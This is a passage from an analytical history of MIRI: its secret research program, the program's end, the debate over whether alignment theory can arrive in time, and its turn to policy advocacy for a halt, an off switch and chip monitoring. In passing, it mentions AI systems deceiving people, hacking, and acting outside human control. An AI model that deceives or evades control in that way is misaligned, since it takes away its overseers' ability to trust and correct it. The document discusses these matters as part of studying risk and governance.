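Soares worried mainly that work on alignment might help others build dangerous AI sooner. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single rounded number, so the user knows how large the error could be. This makes calculations safer but not faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop the machine learning systems that can. If alignment theory turned out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI should publish everything. If it was more like probability theory, publishing might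 do harm. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which it would resemble.

This worry affected the researchers' thinking as well as their publishing. Some said they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Soares also thought outsiders gained little from half-finished ideas, and that explaining them took time MIRI could spend on research.

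Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and to judge recruits, to get criticism from researchers elsewhere, to speed up those researchers' work, and to persuade donors. MIRI could accept these drawbacks partly because, under the division of labor, it did not have to win over the public or the AI profession, which it could hardly have done while keeping most of its work secret. According to Soares, attempts at influence and field-building already made up a large majority of the world's research activity motivated by AGI safety, and MIRI's comparative advantage lay in attacking the problem directly.

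Soares admitted that the case for MIRI's secrecy policy was weaker if AGI was already close, because new theory would have little time to influence how people built AGI. He did not want to rely on that in 2018. But MIRI's leaders later became more convinced that AGI was close, which should have made them less worried about publishing.

### How the program ended

In December 2019 MIRI said it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares gave up the program as his main work, partly because it was moving too slowly for a field "working under a deadline". He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

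These explanations have different implications. If MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, somebody else might succeed with it, but if the theory was wrong, people should try another one. Outsiders could not help settle which explanation was right because MIRI had published so little of the work. So the failure is weak evidence about alignment research in general, and it doesn't even show that the search for an alternative to gradient descent was hopeless. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind that search.

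Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the program, and some moved to new experiments. MIRI considered housing a wider range of research, committing to an entirely new approach, or carrying ideas from the program forward in another form. It said its disappointment had not improved its opinion of anyone else's work, and that whatever it did next probably would not resemble what was popular elsewhere.

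In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), one of its employees said that a "research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The dates don't quite match the 2017 program, so the employee may have meant the program's last phase or an attempt to replace it.

Agent foundations research continued. In the same update that reported the failure, MIRI named new frameworks by Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy as its most interesting public work of 2020. But it did not try to expand the agent foundations team in 2021 or 2022.

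### The writings of 2021 and 2022

Soares and Yudkowsky had no research program to lead, so they spent more time arguing with other researchers and writing down their views. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could still prepare for what he called a miracle, meaning a development that showed his view of the world was partly wrong.

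On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was genuine. He proposed that people measure their work by how much it raises humanity's log odds of survival. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent counts for about as much as raising it from 33 to 50 percent, because each change roughly doubles the odds. So even someone who thought disaster nearly certain would have a reason to do careful work.

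That June, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gave dozens of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. A central one was that builders normally learn from their failures, but nobody would be left to learn from the failure of an AI that could kill everyone. Builders would have to test their methods on weaker systems and hope the methods still worked on the first try with a much stronger one.

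Soares gave a different diagnosis that summer. MIRI's staff later quoted him as saying that alignment was "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field", and perhaps not much harder than problems humanity had solved before. He had lost hope because "nobody seems to be working on the hard bits", and he did not expect most people to see the need for that work until it was too late.

Yudkowsky came to think that lack of time was only part of the problem. He wrote on Twitter that he no longer believed "this civilization as it stands" would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thought our civilization could not tell real alignment research from bogus research, and that people would need to become more intelligent first.

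### The argument from lack of time

By January 2024 MIRI's case had roughly this form:

1. Smarter-than-human AI may come soon.
2. People understand far less about alignment than they will need to.
3. Alignment theory advances slowly.
4. So theory will not arrive in time unless something halts AI development.

We can write this as an inequality, although MIRI did not. Let N be the understanding still missing, r the amount researchers add each year, T the years until somebody builds smarter-than-human AI, and D the years a halt would add. Researchers will finish the theory in time only if r × (T + D) is at least N. Suppose, for illustration, that the missing understanding would take 60 years at the present pace and that smarter-than-human AI is nine years away. Researchers would have to work nearly seven times as fast, or a halt would have to last 51 years.

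Real research doesn't advance at a steady rate, and one of the main objections is based on this. But the inequality helps show what people disagreed about.

#### How much time is left

In the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when AGI would arrive. The median answer was nine years, and the majority expected AGI in less than ten. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one answer of 52.

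These guesses came from people who had chosen to work at an institute worried about AGI, so they are not independent evidence that it was near. Bourgon wrote that there was a great deal of uncertainty, and that by "soon" he meant AGI might well be only a few years away. But if there is a fair chance of that, and the result would be extinction, it is reasonable to plan for it even if the median guess is off by a decade.

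#### How much understanding is missing

MIRI thought that most of the field was either working on problems other than the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. Wei Dai, who had criticised MIRI's neglect of strategy in 2013, doubted that anyone could be so sure this far in advance how hard alignment was. He recalled thinking in 2011 that MIRI was overconfident about solving the problem quickly, and it now seemed to him overconfident in the opposite direction.

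Dai put the chance of doom from a failure of alignment at about 50 percent, counting as doom either extinction or the loss of most of the future's value. Even if alignment succeeded, he put the chance of doom at about 50 percent, which brings the total to about 75 percent. He thought this was more than enough to justify a pause in AI development. But he worried that if MIRI staked its credibility on alignment being extremely hard, and the field then made progress or seemed to, nobody would listen to its other reasons for caution.

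A MIRI employee replied that people there said what they believed, and that others should trust them less if their predictions turned out wrong. He added that Soares had not called the technical problem extremely hard, and that some others at MIRI were much more optimistic than Soares. He also conceded that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he did not expect alignment research to come too late, so much of MIRI's later strategy depends on that disputed expectation.

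It is also possible that people understand very little and don't need to understand much more. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses a scale of difficulty that includes the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. Engineers built working steam engines by noticing and fixing faults, before anyone had a good theory of heat. If alignment is like that, builders can manage without most of the theory MIRI wanted. The essay concludes that an Apollo-scale problem is still very possible, because there is little evidence to rule it out.

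Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports a similar warning from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expects many methods to start failing when AI systems become far more capable than people. If he is right, success with current systems is little evidence of whether MIRI's premise is true.

#### Whether theory has to be slow

MIRI had some evidence on the pace of its research from Soares, who rated its public progress each year from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). In March 2017 he also predicted its progress for the rest of that year.

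| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning under logical uncertainty | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a smarter successor | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying values | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The ratings are subjective, and the predictions for 2017 are low partly because researchers were moving to private work. Still, theory does not seem to have been slow everywhere. MIRI did well on how an ideal agent should reason about mathematics it has not yet proved, but badly on how to make an AI safe when its designers have made a mistake and how to tell it what people want. For both 2015 and 2016, Soares predicted a 3 for tolerating errors and later rated the result a 1. If these parts of the problem mattered most, the record supports his pessimism more than MIRI's successes would suggest.

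The most developed objection came in a long reply under the January 2024 post, apparently by the LessWrong user aysja. The writer thought people might solve alignment within ten years, or perhaps much sooner. The writer argued that only about 10 to 20 people had tried to develop original approaches, and many of them shared the same basic concepts, so their failure was little evidence that others would fail.

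Suppose, to use some more invented numbers, that each independent attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. The chance that 15 attempts all fail is 0.98 to the power of 15, or about 74 percent, so we should not conclude much when they do. With 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 percent. But this calculation works only if the attempts are independent. A hundred people who share one mistaken assumption may all fail because of it, which is why the writer wanted more people with their own ways of framing the problem.

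The same commenter argued that conceptual progress is often hard to see until it suddenly arrives, and gave Newton, Darwin and Einstein as examples. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, because they took absolute rest for granted. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the last step.

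This history shows that slow progress so far doesn't guarantee slow progress later, but it is less encouraging about meeting deadlines. Its examples were chosen afterwards from people who succeeded, and in the ether example the field stayed stuck for decades. The commenter's ten years were also about the same as the median in MIRI's poll, so even this more hopeful view left little margin.

The reply also included a sharper criticism, that MIRI was treating the limits of its own framework as the limits of the field. The writer admired Yudkowsky's early essays but thought some of their basic commitments were wrong. The uncertainty Soares expressed in 2020 gives this criticism some support. If he could not rule out that flaws in MIRI's theory had caused the program to fail, the failure was a reason to doubt MIRI's framework as well as the prospects of research.

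MIRI's leaders would answer that they had examined the alternatives and judged them inadequate. Bourgon agreed with the commenter that any breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction. They disagreed mainly about how much to rely on one.

A commenter on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* argued for continuing to fund conceptual work even if it is slow. Academics have collected a vast amount of data on the structure of the human cortex, but it is almost no help in deciding whether the brain uses the same algorithm throughout, because nobody knows how the structure relates to what the brain does. More experiments on AI could be just as unhelpful if researchers don't know what they are looking for.

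Other readers thought MIRI's pessimism was slowing the field. One wrote that it had demoralised young people who might have worked on the problem. Another agreed that it was demoralising but did not blame MIRI, because it had seriously tried. A third suggested training people for several years, as universities do, before giving up on finding enough of them. I think these are fair points about how MIRI might have raised r, but they don't show that MIRI could have raised it enough.

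### AI assistants and the effect of a halt

Two further objections came up after the June 2024 announcement, in the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's newsletter. One reader, who had drafted an open letter against the decision to part with the team, thought there might be a period when AI systems were good enough to help with alignment research but not yet dangerous enough to end it. The reader argued that theory should be ready by then, because a researcher who already knows the right questions can make much better use of a fast assistant.

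AI systems have since become able to do research-level mathematics, so such a period seemed more plausible by 2026 than it had in 2024. This could raise r a great deal for the parts of agent foundations that are already precise, but it helps less with the rest. Soares had written in 2018 that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and that he could not yet name the alignment problem precisely. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but people still have to judge whether the theorem is relevant to keeping an AI safe. Yudkowsky's complaint that civilisation can't tell real alignment research from bogus research applies to this judgment too, which would become more urgent if results came faster.

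The reader with the open letter eventually withheld it, having decided after talking with the team that its members would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and set their own agenda. This reason had little to do with AI assistants.

Another reader asked why an institute that wanted a halt would stop supporting theory. A halt is useful because of what people do with the extra time. A third commenter said the goal should be to maximise the delay multiplied by the rate of insight, so a year's delay achieves very little if nobody learns anything during it.

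In January 2024, MIRI said it had grown more doubtful that technical research could produce results soon enough without policies that delayed smarter-than-human AI.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, expected to sponsor more, and was open to projects that would be valuable with or without a pause. He said its leaders collectively did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though he thought it was good that the work existed.

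A fuller answer may lie in a footnote from January, in which Bourgon mentioned that Soares and Yudkowsky both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by copying minds into computers, and to leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. On this view, r is close to zero until that happens, and even a long halt would not make present-day theory very valuable.

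The position is consistent, but it would require a long halt. Readers who discussed the biological routes disagreed about whether gene editing could work at all, and even its supporters spoke of the next few decades. The position also doesn't imply that theory should stop in the meantime. The reader who had asked about the halt pointed out that enhanced researchers would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to build on. One MIRI employee thought the institute probably shouldn't work on enhancement directly, and preferred to encourage others to. MIRI was therefore leaving both current theory and enhancement to others, and concentrating on getting the halt.

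### Parting with the agent foundations team

MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. It explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, they lost confidence that the work would produce significant results in time and moved to other priorities.

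In the announcement, MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" as a true attempt at one of humanity's most important problems, and did not blame the team. It also did not point to any particular event since January, when Bourgon had written that MIRI was continuing its alignment research programs and expanding its research team. In April, Harlan wrote that MIRI was still supporting several technical programs. But MIRI had made no effort to enlarge the agent foundations team in 2021 and 2022, so its leaders' enthusiasm had probably been fading for some time.

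As alternatives, senior staff considered redirecting the team to other research or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a charity lends a project its legal status and handles its money. MIRI had done the same with AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. Donors would have restricted their funding to this purpose, so the team would not have had to compete with MIRI's other plans for money.

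MIRI wrote only that parting ways "made the most sense" and did not say what was wrong with the alternatives. Cost alone does not seem to explain why MIRI rejected sponsorship. One reader saw an advantage in a clean break, because MIRI could take controversial political positions without making it harder for the researchers to raise money from people who disagreed.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, had disagreed with putting research second. In a note to the January post, she argued that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards, and to hire more people for empirical work. MIRI later considered redirecting the team in a similar way, but rejected the idea.

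MIRI chose to focus on mathematics in April 2013, partly because it believed it had a comparative advantage there. The team that did the most to continue that work left MIRI in 2024, about eleven weeks after Oxford closed FHI.

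## MIRI's turn to communications and policy

When the agent foundations team left in June 2024, MIRI had been moving toward public communication for more than a year. In October 2023 it announced that technical research was no longer its top priority, at least for the foreseeable future (MIRI, 2023). MIRI had cut back its outreach in 2013 and aimed most of what remained at people who might join the technical work, but now it wanted to reach governments and the public.

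### Communications, policy and technical governance

In its January 2024 strategy, MIRI listed policy, communications and research as its objectives. The policy objective was to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Communications meant explaining MIRI's view of the danger to a broad audience, and MIRI saw this mainly as a way to bring about such an agreement.

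Technical governance is research on how governments could specify, monitor and enforce rules for AI. For example, while someone doing policy work might try to persuade a senator that the world needs a limit on training powerful AI, a technical governance researcher would work out how an inspector could tell whether a data centre was breaking that limit. MIRI told donors that it expected to spend roughly $8 million in 2026, including about $2.3 million on research. Only a small part of the research money was for alignment, because MIRI counts most of its technical governance as research in its budget.

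MIRI's status as a 501(c)(3) charity limits its political work. It can publish research, warn the public and advise officials who ask, but it can't campaign for or against candidates, and it can do only a limited amount of lobbying for or against particular laws. Gretta Duleba, MIRI's new communications manager, explained in 2023 that the lobbying limit covered salaried staff time as well as other spending. She thought MIRI was unlikely to set up a policy division and expected it to advise allies such as the Center for AI Policy instead.

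A reader pointed out that MIRI could fairly easily start a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), which allows much more lobbying. So the charity rules don't fully explain MIRI's caution. Another employee gave a simpler reason, that dealing directly with policymakers was "pretty far outside of our area of expertise".

MIRI soon became less cautious. In its April 2024 newsletter, Stewart announced a technical governance team whose duties would include consulting for policymakers. By late 2025, Bourgon, Soares and the team's researchers were holding most of MIRI's meetings with officials.

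### The public response in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reportedly gained 100 million users within two months. Some people at MIRI found the underlying AI and its successor, GPT-4, more impressive than they had expected. They now thought it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in method. ChatGPT also let people outside the field see for themselves what AI could do.

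In February 2023 Yudkowsky explained his fears on *Bankless*, a cryptocurrency podcast. The next month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems stronger than GPT-4. Yudkowsky answered in TIME magazine that six months was not enough. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, under an international agreement that governments would enforce. The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and drew questions at a White House press briefing.

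The line that drew the most criticism was Yudkowsky's statement on enforcement, that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Duleba, who had helped edit the draft before she joined MIRI, later said she was comfortable calling the wording a mistake. MIRI had not foreseen how people would take it, and would otherwise have made the meaning clearer. She did not withdraw the underlying point that a ban needs some way of dealing with those who ignore it.

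The general reaction was better than MIRI had expected. According to one employee, the prevailing view at MIRI had long been that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite people and make them build it faster. MIRI's staff were also used to people in the technology industry dismissing their arguments, and had assumed that everyone else would too. After seven months of interviews and polls, an employee said they thought it was time to alarm people, and encouraged readers to start telling their friends and families about the danger.

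Page views and questions at a briefing show that people paid attention, but not that they agreed. MIRI had better evidence of agreement in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. As MIRI (2024) noted, the signatories included the three most cited researchers in AI and leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. But the statement did not call for a halt, and those three companies kept building more powerful systems.

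During the same months, Bourgon took over from Soares as MIRI's leader, on a trial basis in February and formally in June. The trial began before the TIME article came out, so the article can't have prompted it. MIRI said the change was partly to recognize that Bourgon had long been running the organization day to day. Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years, and that he had seen few hopeful paths until public awareness of AI opened up new ones. He thought Bourgon was better placed to pursue them.

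Soares became president and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. They and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a budget to fund what he preferred. MIRI still continued to close projects, and in May 2024 it shut down the Visible Thoughts Project, which had offered more than $1 million for a dataset that could train AI models to show more of their inner workings. MIRI had hoped the prize would attract someone who could build an organisation around the project, but it did not, and after two and a half years the data would have been much less useful.

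In December 2023 Bourgon was one of sixteen people at a closed-door US Senate forum on AI risk. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Bourgon was heartened that senators and their staff listened and took notes, which he would not have predicted at the start of the year.

### Why MIRI asks for a halt

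MIRI had always thought a worldwide ban would be very difficult to get. Until recently it had placed more hope in a technical solution, though progress was slow. By January 2024 it had lost much of that hope because of the pace of research, and the public response had made a ban look somewhat less hopeless. It therefore moved its effort to policy and communications. It still thought policy was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

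This is a reasonable way to compare plans for humanity. But a small institute also has to consider how much its own staff can add to each plan. If they can't improve a plan's 3 percent chance of success, they might do more good by raising another plan's chances from 1 to 2 percent. So MIRI needed a reason to think it had something to contribute to politics.

Many organisations were already working on AI policy by building coalitions and striking bargains. In the communications strategy that MIRI published in May 2024, Duleba wrote that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She wrote that MIRI could state its full view publicly. It would not try to protect its credibility by staying within the Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as respectable, because "we want to shatter it".

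The aim she set out was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. She expected ordinary legislation to fail because politicians would compromise on any law until it no longer worked. She thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

MIRI's view of the danger also counts against partial measures. If a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, a law that stops nine companies out of ten achieves little unless it also stops or slows the tenth. This is also why MIRI wants the ban to cover the whole world. The argument is weaker against rules that slow the whole industry, because the delay might help, especially if researchers used the time well.

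MIRI says it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, and wants the halt to last only until people understand AI far better and can keep it out of malicious or careless hands. Regulators might struggle to tell when that point had come. MIRI thought Soares's proposal to enhance human intelligence first would largely avoid this problem, because success at that would be easier to recognise.

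#### The off switch

If there isn't enough political will for a ban, MIRI's second choice is what it calls an off switch. By this it means the laws, controls on computing hardware and working procedures that governments and companies would need to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. Governments could build it without yet agreeing that AI is likely to kill everyone, as long as they agreed that they might someday want to stop.

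The fullest early description is in Bourgon's (2023) *Written statement* to the Senate forum. He wanted a new federal office that could license frontier AI development. Until then, Congress could require companies to test their systems for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the government's AI Safety Institute, which could be given the power to stop a project if the results revealed a national security emergency. He noted that President Biden's recent executive order required companies to report test results but was ambiguous about whether they had to run the tests. Companies that only had to report results would have a reason not to test.

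Abroad, the United States would lead a coalition of countries that pledged not to build smarter-than-human AI, or let anyone else build it on their territory, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Members would use export controls to keep countries outside the coalition from getting advanced chips or the means to make them.

The scheme depends on chips because they are the hardest ingredient to get. Anyone can copy a program, but training a leading AI system takes a lot of expensive hardware, which inspectors can find and count. Bourgon proposed a register showing where advanced chips were, who owned them and what they were for. An international alliance could then confine the chips to a limited number of large sites and monitor them all in the same way, with no exceptions for governments or their armed forces. Congress could also fund research on verifying whether a given group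 of chips was being used to develop AI.

If better methods let developers build dangerous systems with less hardware, inspectors will have to watch smaller and smaller sites, so the scheme would probably get harder to enforce over time. A long halt would presumably also have to restrict research on those methods, which is much harder to detect than a data centre.

Bourgon's list includes several of the smaller measures that Duleba distrusted a few months later, such as mandatory testing and clearer liability for companies. The two documents are compatible if MIRI welcomes such measures as steps toward a halt and objects only to treating them as a substitute for one. The governance team has also worked this way. In spring 2024 it sent comments to the US government on openly released AI models and on how federal agencies should buy AI, and to the United Nations on its interim report on AI governance.

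The team later compared four possible courses in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The first is to build an off switch and then halt AI development. The second is a national project that builds advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. The third is light regulation, much like today's. In the fourth, countries hold each other back with sabotage and the threat of it. The team judged that every course except the halt appeared to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Its members worked at MIRI and shared its view of alignment, so the paper is a more detailed version of MIRI's argument rather than independent support for it.

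### Objections to the new strategy

Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, agreed that MIRI could help with a short push for regulation. But in her dissenting note to the January 2024 strategy, she appealed to comparative advantage, as MIRI had when it chose mathematics in 2013. Bourgon's argument that hopes for research had fallen and hopes for policy had risen did not really address this objection.

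She also thought MIRI was choosing the wrong audience. She wanted it to make technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, to scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, rather than philosophical arguments to the public. Regulators did not yet know how to write safety standards around reliable measurements, and she thought somebody outside the companies should help them learn how. She expected more to come from influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation within one to three years.

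MIRI accepted part of this. The new governance team at first consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and its tasks included studying safety standards and the weaknesses of companies' own policies. But in May, Duleba wrote that MIRI did not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think it had to. It would look for policy advisers, particularly in national security, who reasoned carefully about risk. Nearly three years after Thiergart's note, her doubts about quick regulatory success look justified in the case of a halt, though this doesn't show that her own approach would have achieved more.

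Wei Dai worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment research made progress or merely seemed to. A MIRI employee also replied that the organisation wasn't relying only on the claim that alignment was extremely hard. Yudkowsky's TED talk and TIME article emphasised that alignment was unsolved and made other points too, but did not go into how hard he thought it was.

This helps a little, because someone can believe that alignment is only moderately difficult and still think that companies should not build superintelligence before solving it. But MIRI's case for a halt depended heavily on the expectation that alignment research would come too late, and it would be less persuasive if apparent progress made the public doubt this.

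#### Informed critics

Under its communications strategy, MIRI planned to produce mostly introductory material for people who had never heard the argument. Duleba wrote that MIRI still wanted to talk with very technical people, partly because only they could hold it to a high standard. But some critics who already knew the argument thought MIRI wasn't meeting that standard.

One dispute was whether MIRI, if it can predict the eventual outcome, should also be able to make testable predictions about what happens before then. A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy drew a comparison with climate scientists. Those who forecast the climate of 2100 nearly always have something to say about 2040 and 2070 too, even though they can't predict tomorrow's weather, and the commenter thought we would rightly distrust them if they didn't.

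An employee later defended MIRI with an example from chess. Nobody can predict which moves a strong chess program will make against an amateur, but it's easy to predict who will win, so somebody could be sure of an ending without knowing the steps. However, we are confident about chess programs because we have watched them win many thousands of games, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. A critic objected that MIRI claimed AI would kill everyone, and that showing AI would be hard to make safe was not enough to support this. An AI might, for example, defeat us and then make a deal. The employee replied that some of MIRI's earlier predictions were coming true, such as deception and hacking by AI systems. These are better evidence that AI is hard to make safe than that it would kill everyone.

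Clara Collier, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book in *Asterisk* magazine, argued that they had not updated their views. In 2008 Yudkowsky had imagined programmers writing AI by hand, and had been sceptical of neural networks. Today's leading systems are neural networks trained on huge amounts of human writing, yet he had reached the same conclusions about them. She suggested that this training might give an AI human values and ways of thinking, which would be a reason for more optimism.

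The employee answered that MIRI's case had never depended on the type of AI. Any system powerful enough to do what people hope for, such as ending disease or war, would be very hard to make safe, because far more possible systems are indifferent to human welfare than care about it. Training makes the problem harder, since developers understand a trained system less well than one they wrote themselves. The employee added that the book's online supplement discussed the point about human writing at length.

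The reply explains why new technology did not reassure Yudkowsky. It doesn't show that his conclusion is nearly certain, because we can infer little from the number of possible indifferent systems about which systems a particular training method tends to produce. That depends on details of training that experts still dispute.

### The book and the treaty drafts

In the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if any group builds superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everybody will die, and that governments can still prevent this. Duleba's strategy had called for "a short, powerful book for general audiences", with a detailed online reference to cover the complications. According to a hiring post from MIRI, the communications team organised itself in 2025 around the single goal of a successful launch.

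The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. People with widely differing views endorsed it, including the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the economist Ben Bernanke and several former national security officials. By June 2026 it had been translated into seven languages. MIRI made no profit from the book, which cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

The book's effect on policy is harder to judge. MIRI (2026) reported that several members of Congress had said it influenced their thinking, that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026, and that Yudkowsky and Soares joined other researchers to brief Senator Bernie Sanders. These signs that the book reached some legislators come mainly from MIRI, which has an interest in the book's success. MIRI said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and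 planned to hire someone to measure which of its arguments worked.

The governance team wrote an annotated draft treaty, which MIRI put on the book's website at the launch, and then developed it into a draft international agreement. The drafts were meant to show that a halt was possible. Critics of a halt often say that no such agreement could work, and that claim is easier to test against definite terms than against a slogan. The drafts were useful for this even if no government took them up, but they do not show that rival powers would sign or obey such an agreement.

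Late in 2025 MIRI said the team was only beginning to move from these general questions to specific ones, such as which laws Congress would have to pass before anyone could monitor chips. It wanted packages that a sympathetic politician could use immediately. The team had also taken part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher, a researcher on the team, spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how to verify compliance with rules on AI. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) listed six new papers by the team for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference.

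MIRI's communications work changed after the launch. In 2024 it had said it would not invest in protests, though some staff took part as individuals. In 2026 it used its newsletters to advertise two marches in San Francisco, with Soares due to speak at the first, and to ask readers to urge their political representatives to support a halt. Other organisations ran the marches, so MIRI had not quite reversed its policy, but it was now openly encouraging people to attend.

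MIRI also broadened its subject matter with AI StopWatch, a daily news service it started in 2026 that covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI hoped that people who came for the other subjects would become more willing to consider extinction, its main one. Yudkowsky, though, had complained in 2024 about people stretching "AI safety" to cover such things as whether banks' AI systems make fair loans, and had wanted a separate name for keeping AI from killing everyone.

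### Staff and money

At the end of 2024 MIRI had about $16 million in reserve. It expected this to last just over two years, which was its usual minimum, so it cancelled a planned fundraiser. It had spent less than expected, partly because hiring took time, and its investments had done well. It had projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024, compared with a peak of $7.7 million in 2020, when its research staff was at its largest.

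One reader found it unusual that the year-end update had almost no details of what MIRI had done that year, and asked why anyone should donate. A member of the communications team conceded that the post had few details. Much of the year had gone into hiring, training and starting long projects, and the employee thought it reasonable for donors to wait. MIRI did not know whether the people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for communications and policy work.

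In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It had spent about $7.1 million that year and expected to have $10 million left. Its communications team had about seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and MIRI hoped to expand it. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the fundraiser raised about $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

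The fundraiser reached 57 percent of its target but was still MIRI's largest ever. Of about 350 individual donors, 195 were new, and they gave 38 percent of the money from individuals. The new strategy had therefore attracted new supporters, though MIRI still depended mostly on people who had given before.

Two much larger gifts followed in early 2026: $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Together with the fundraiser and the expected reserves, they brought the total to about $26 million before that year's spending, enough for a little over three years at the $8 million MIRI expected to spend that year. Moskovitz's gift alone was nearly three times the fundraiser's total, so MIRI's financial security depended more on one rich supporter than on broad public backing. MIRI's most recent updates, in early December 2026, did not include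 a new fundraiser, and it no longer urgently needed one.

### Where a halt stands

As of late 2026, no international agreement or US law required a halt to AI development. At a forum he hosted in April 2026, Sanders said the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat". He favoured international cooperation and cited past agreements on nuclear weapons as a reason for hope.

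Washington was considering much milder measures. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that President Trump had signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models. Two members of the House released a draft bill that would require developers to hire licensed outside auditors and would block many state laws on AI development for three years. Transformer considered it the best AI safety bill so far but doubted it would pass. These measures could build some of the expertise and authority that an off switch would need, but neither would stop the development of superintelligence.

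The same month, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or halt frontier AI work temporarily, so that society and alignment research could catch up. This is close to MIRI's off switch, and MIRI urged its readers to contact their representatives while the statement was in the news. But Anthropic asked for the option to pause, while MIRI wants governments to halt the work now and keep it halted until the danger is understood.

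By the autumn, many more people were talking about slowing AI development. MIRI wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun. It linked this to the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls for a possible slowdown by the heads of AI companies and over a thousand employees, and a series of incidents in which AI systems had acted outside human control. After the November elections, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his weekly newsletter, *AI #193*, that the new Congress was worried about AI.

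The evidence so far doesn't justify crediting MIRI with this change. Most of the events it listed happened at AI companies, and the incidents would have alarmed people even if nobody at MIRI had written a book. MIRI had been making the argument for over two decades, so it probably influenced some of those who spoke up, and it may have given legislators a way to understand what they were seeing. But nobody has measured how much difference that made. In October, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189* that opponents trying to stop the shift in opinion were attacking anyone associated with AI safety, and the effective altruism movement in particular.

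MIRI's own request had not changed. In an interview published on 21 October 2026, Soares said governments should halt the training of general-purpose AI but leave researchers free to work on narrower systems for uses such as treating cancer and driving cars. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 50 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026).

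## How and why Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

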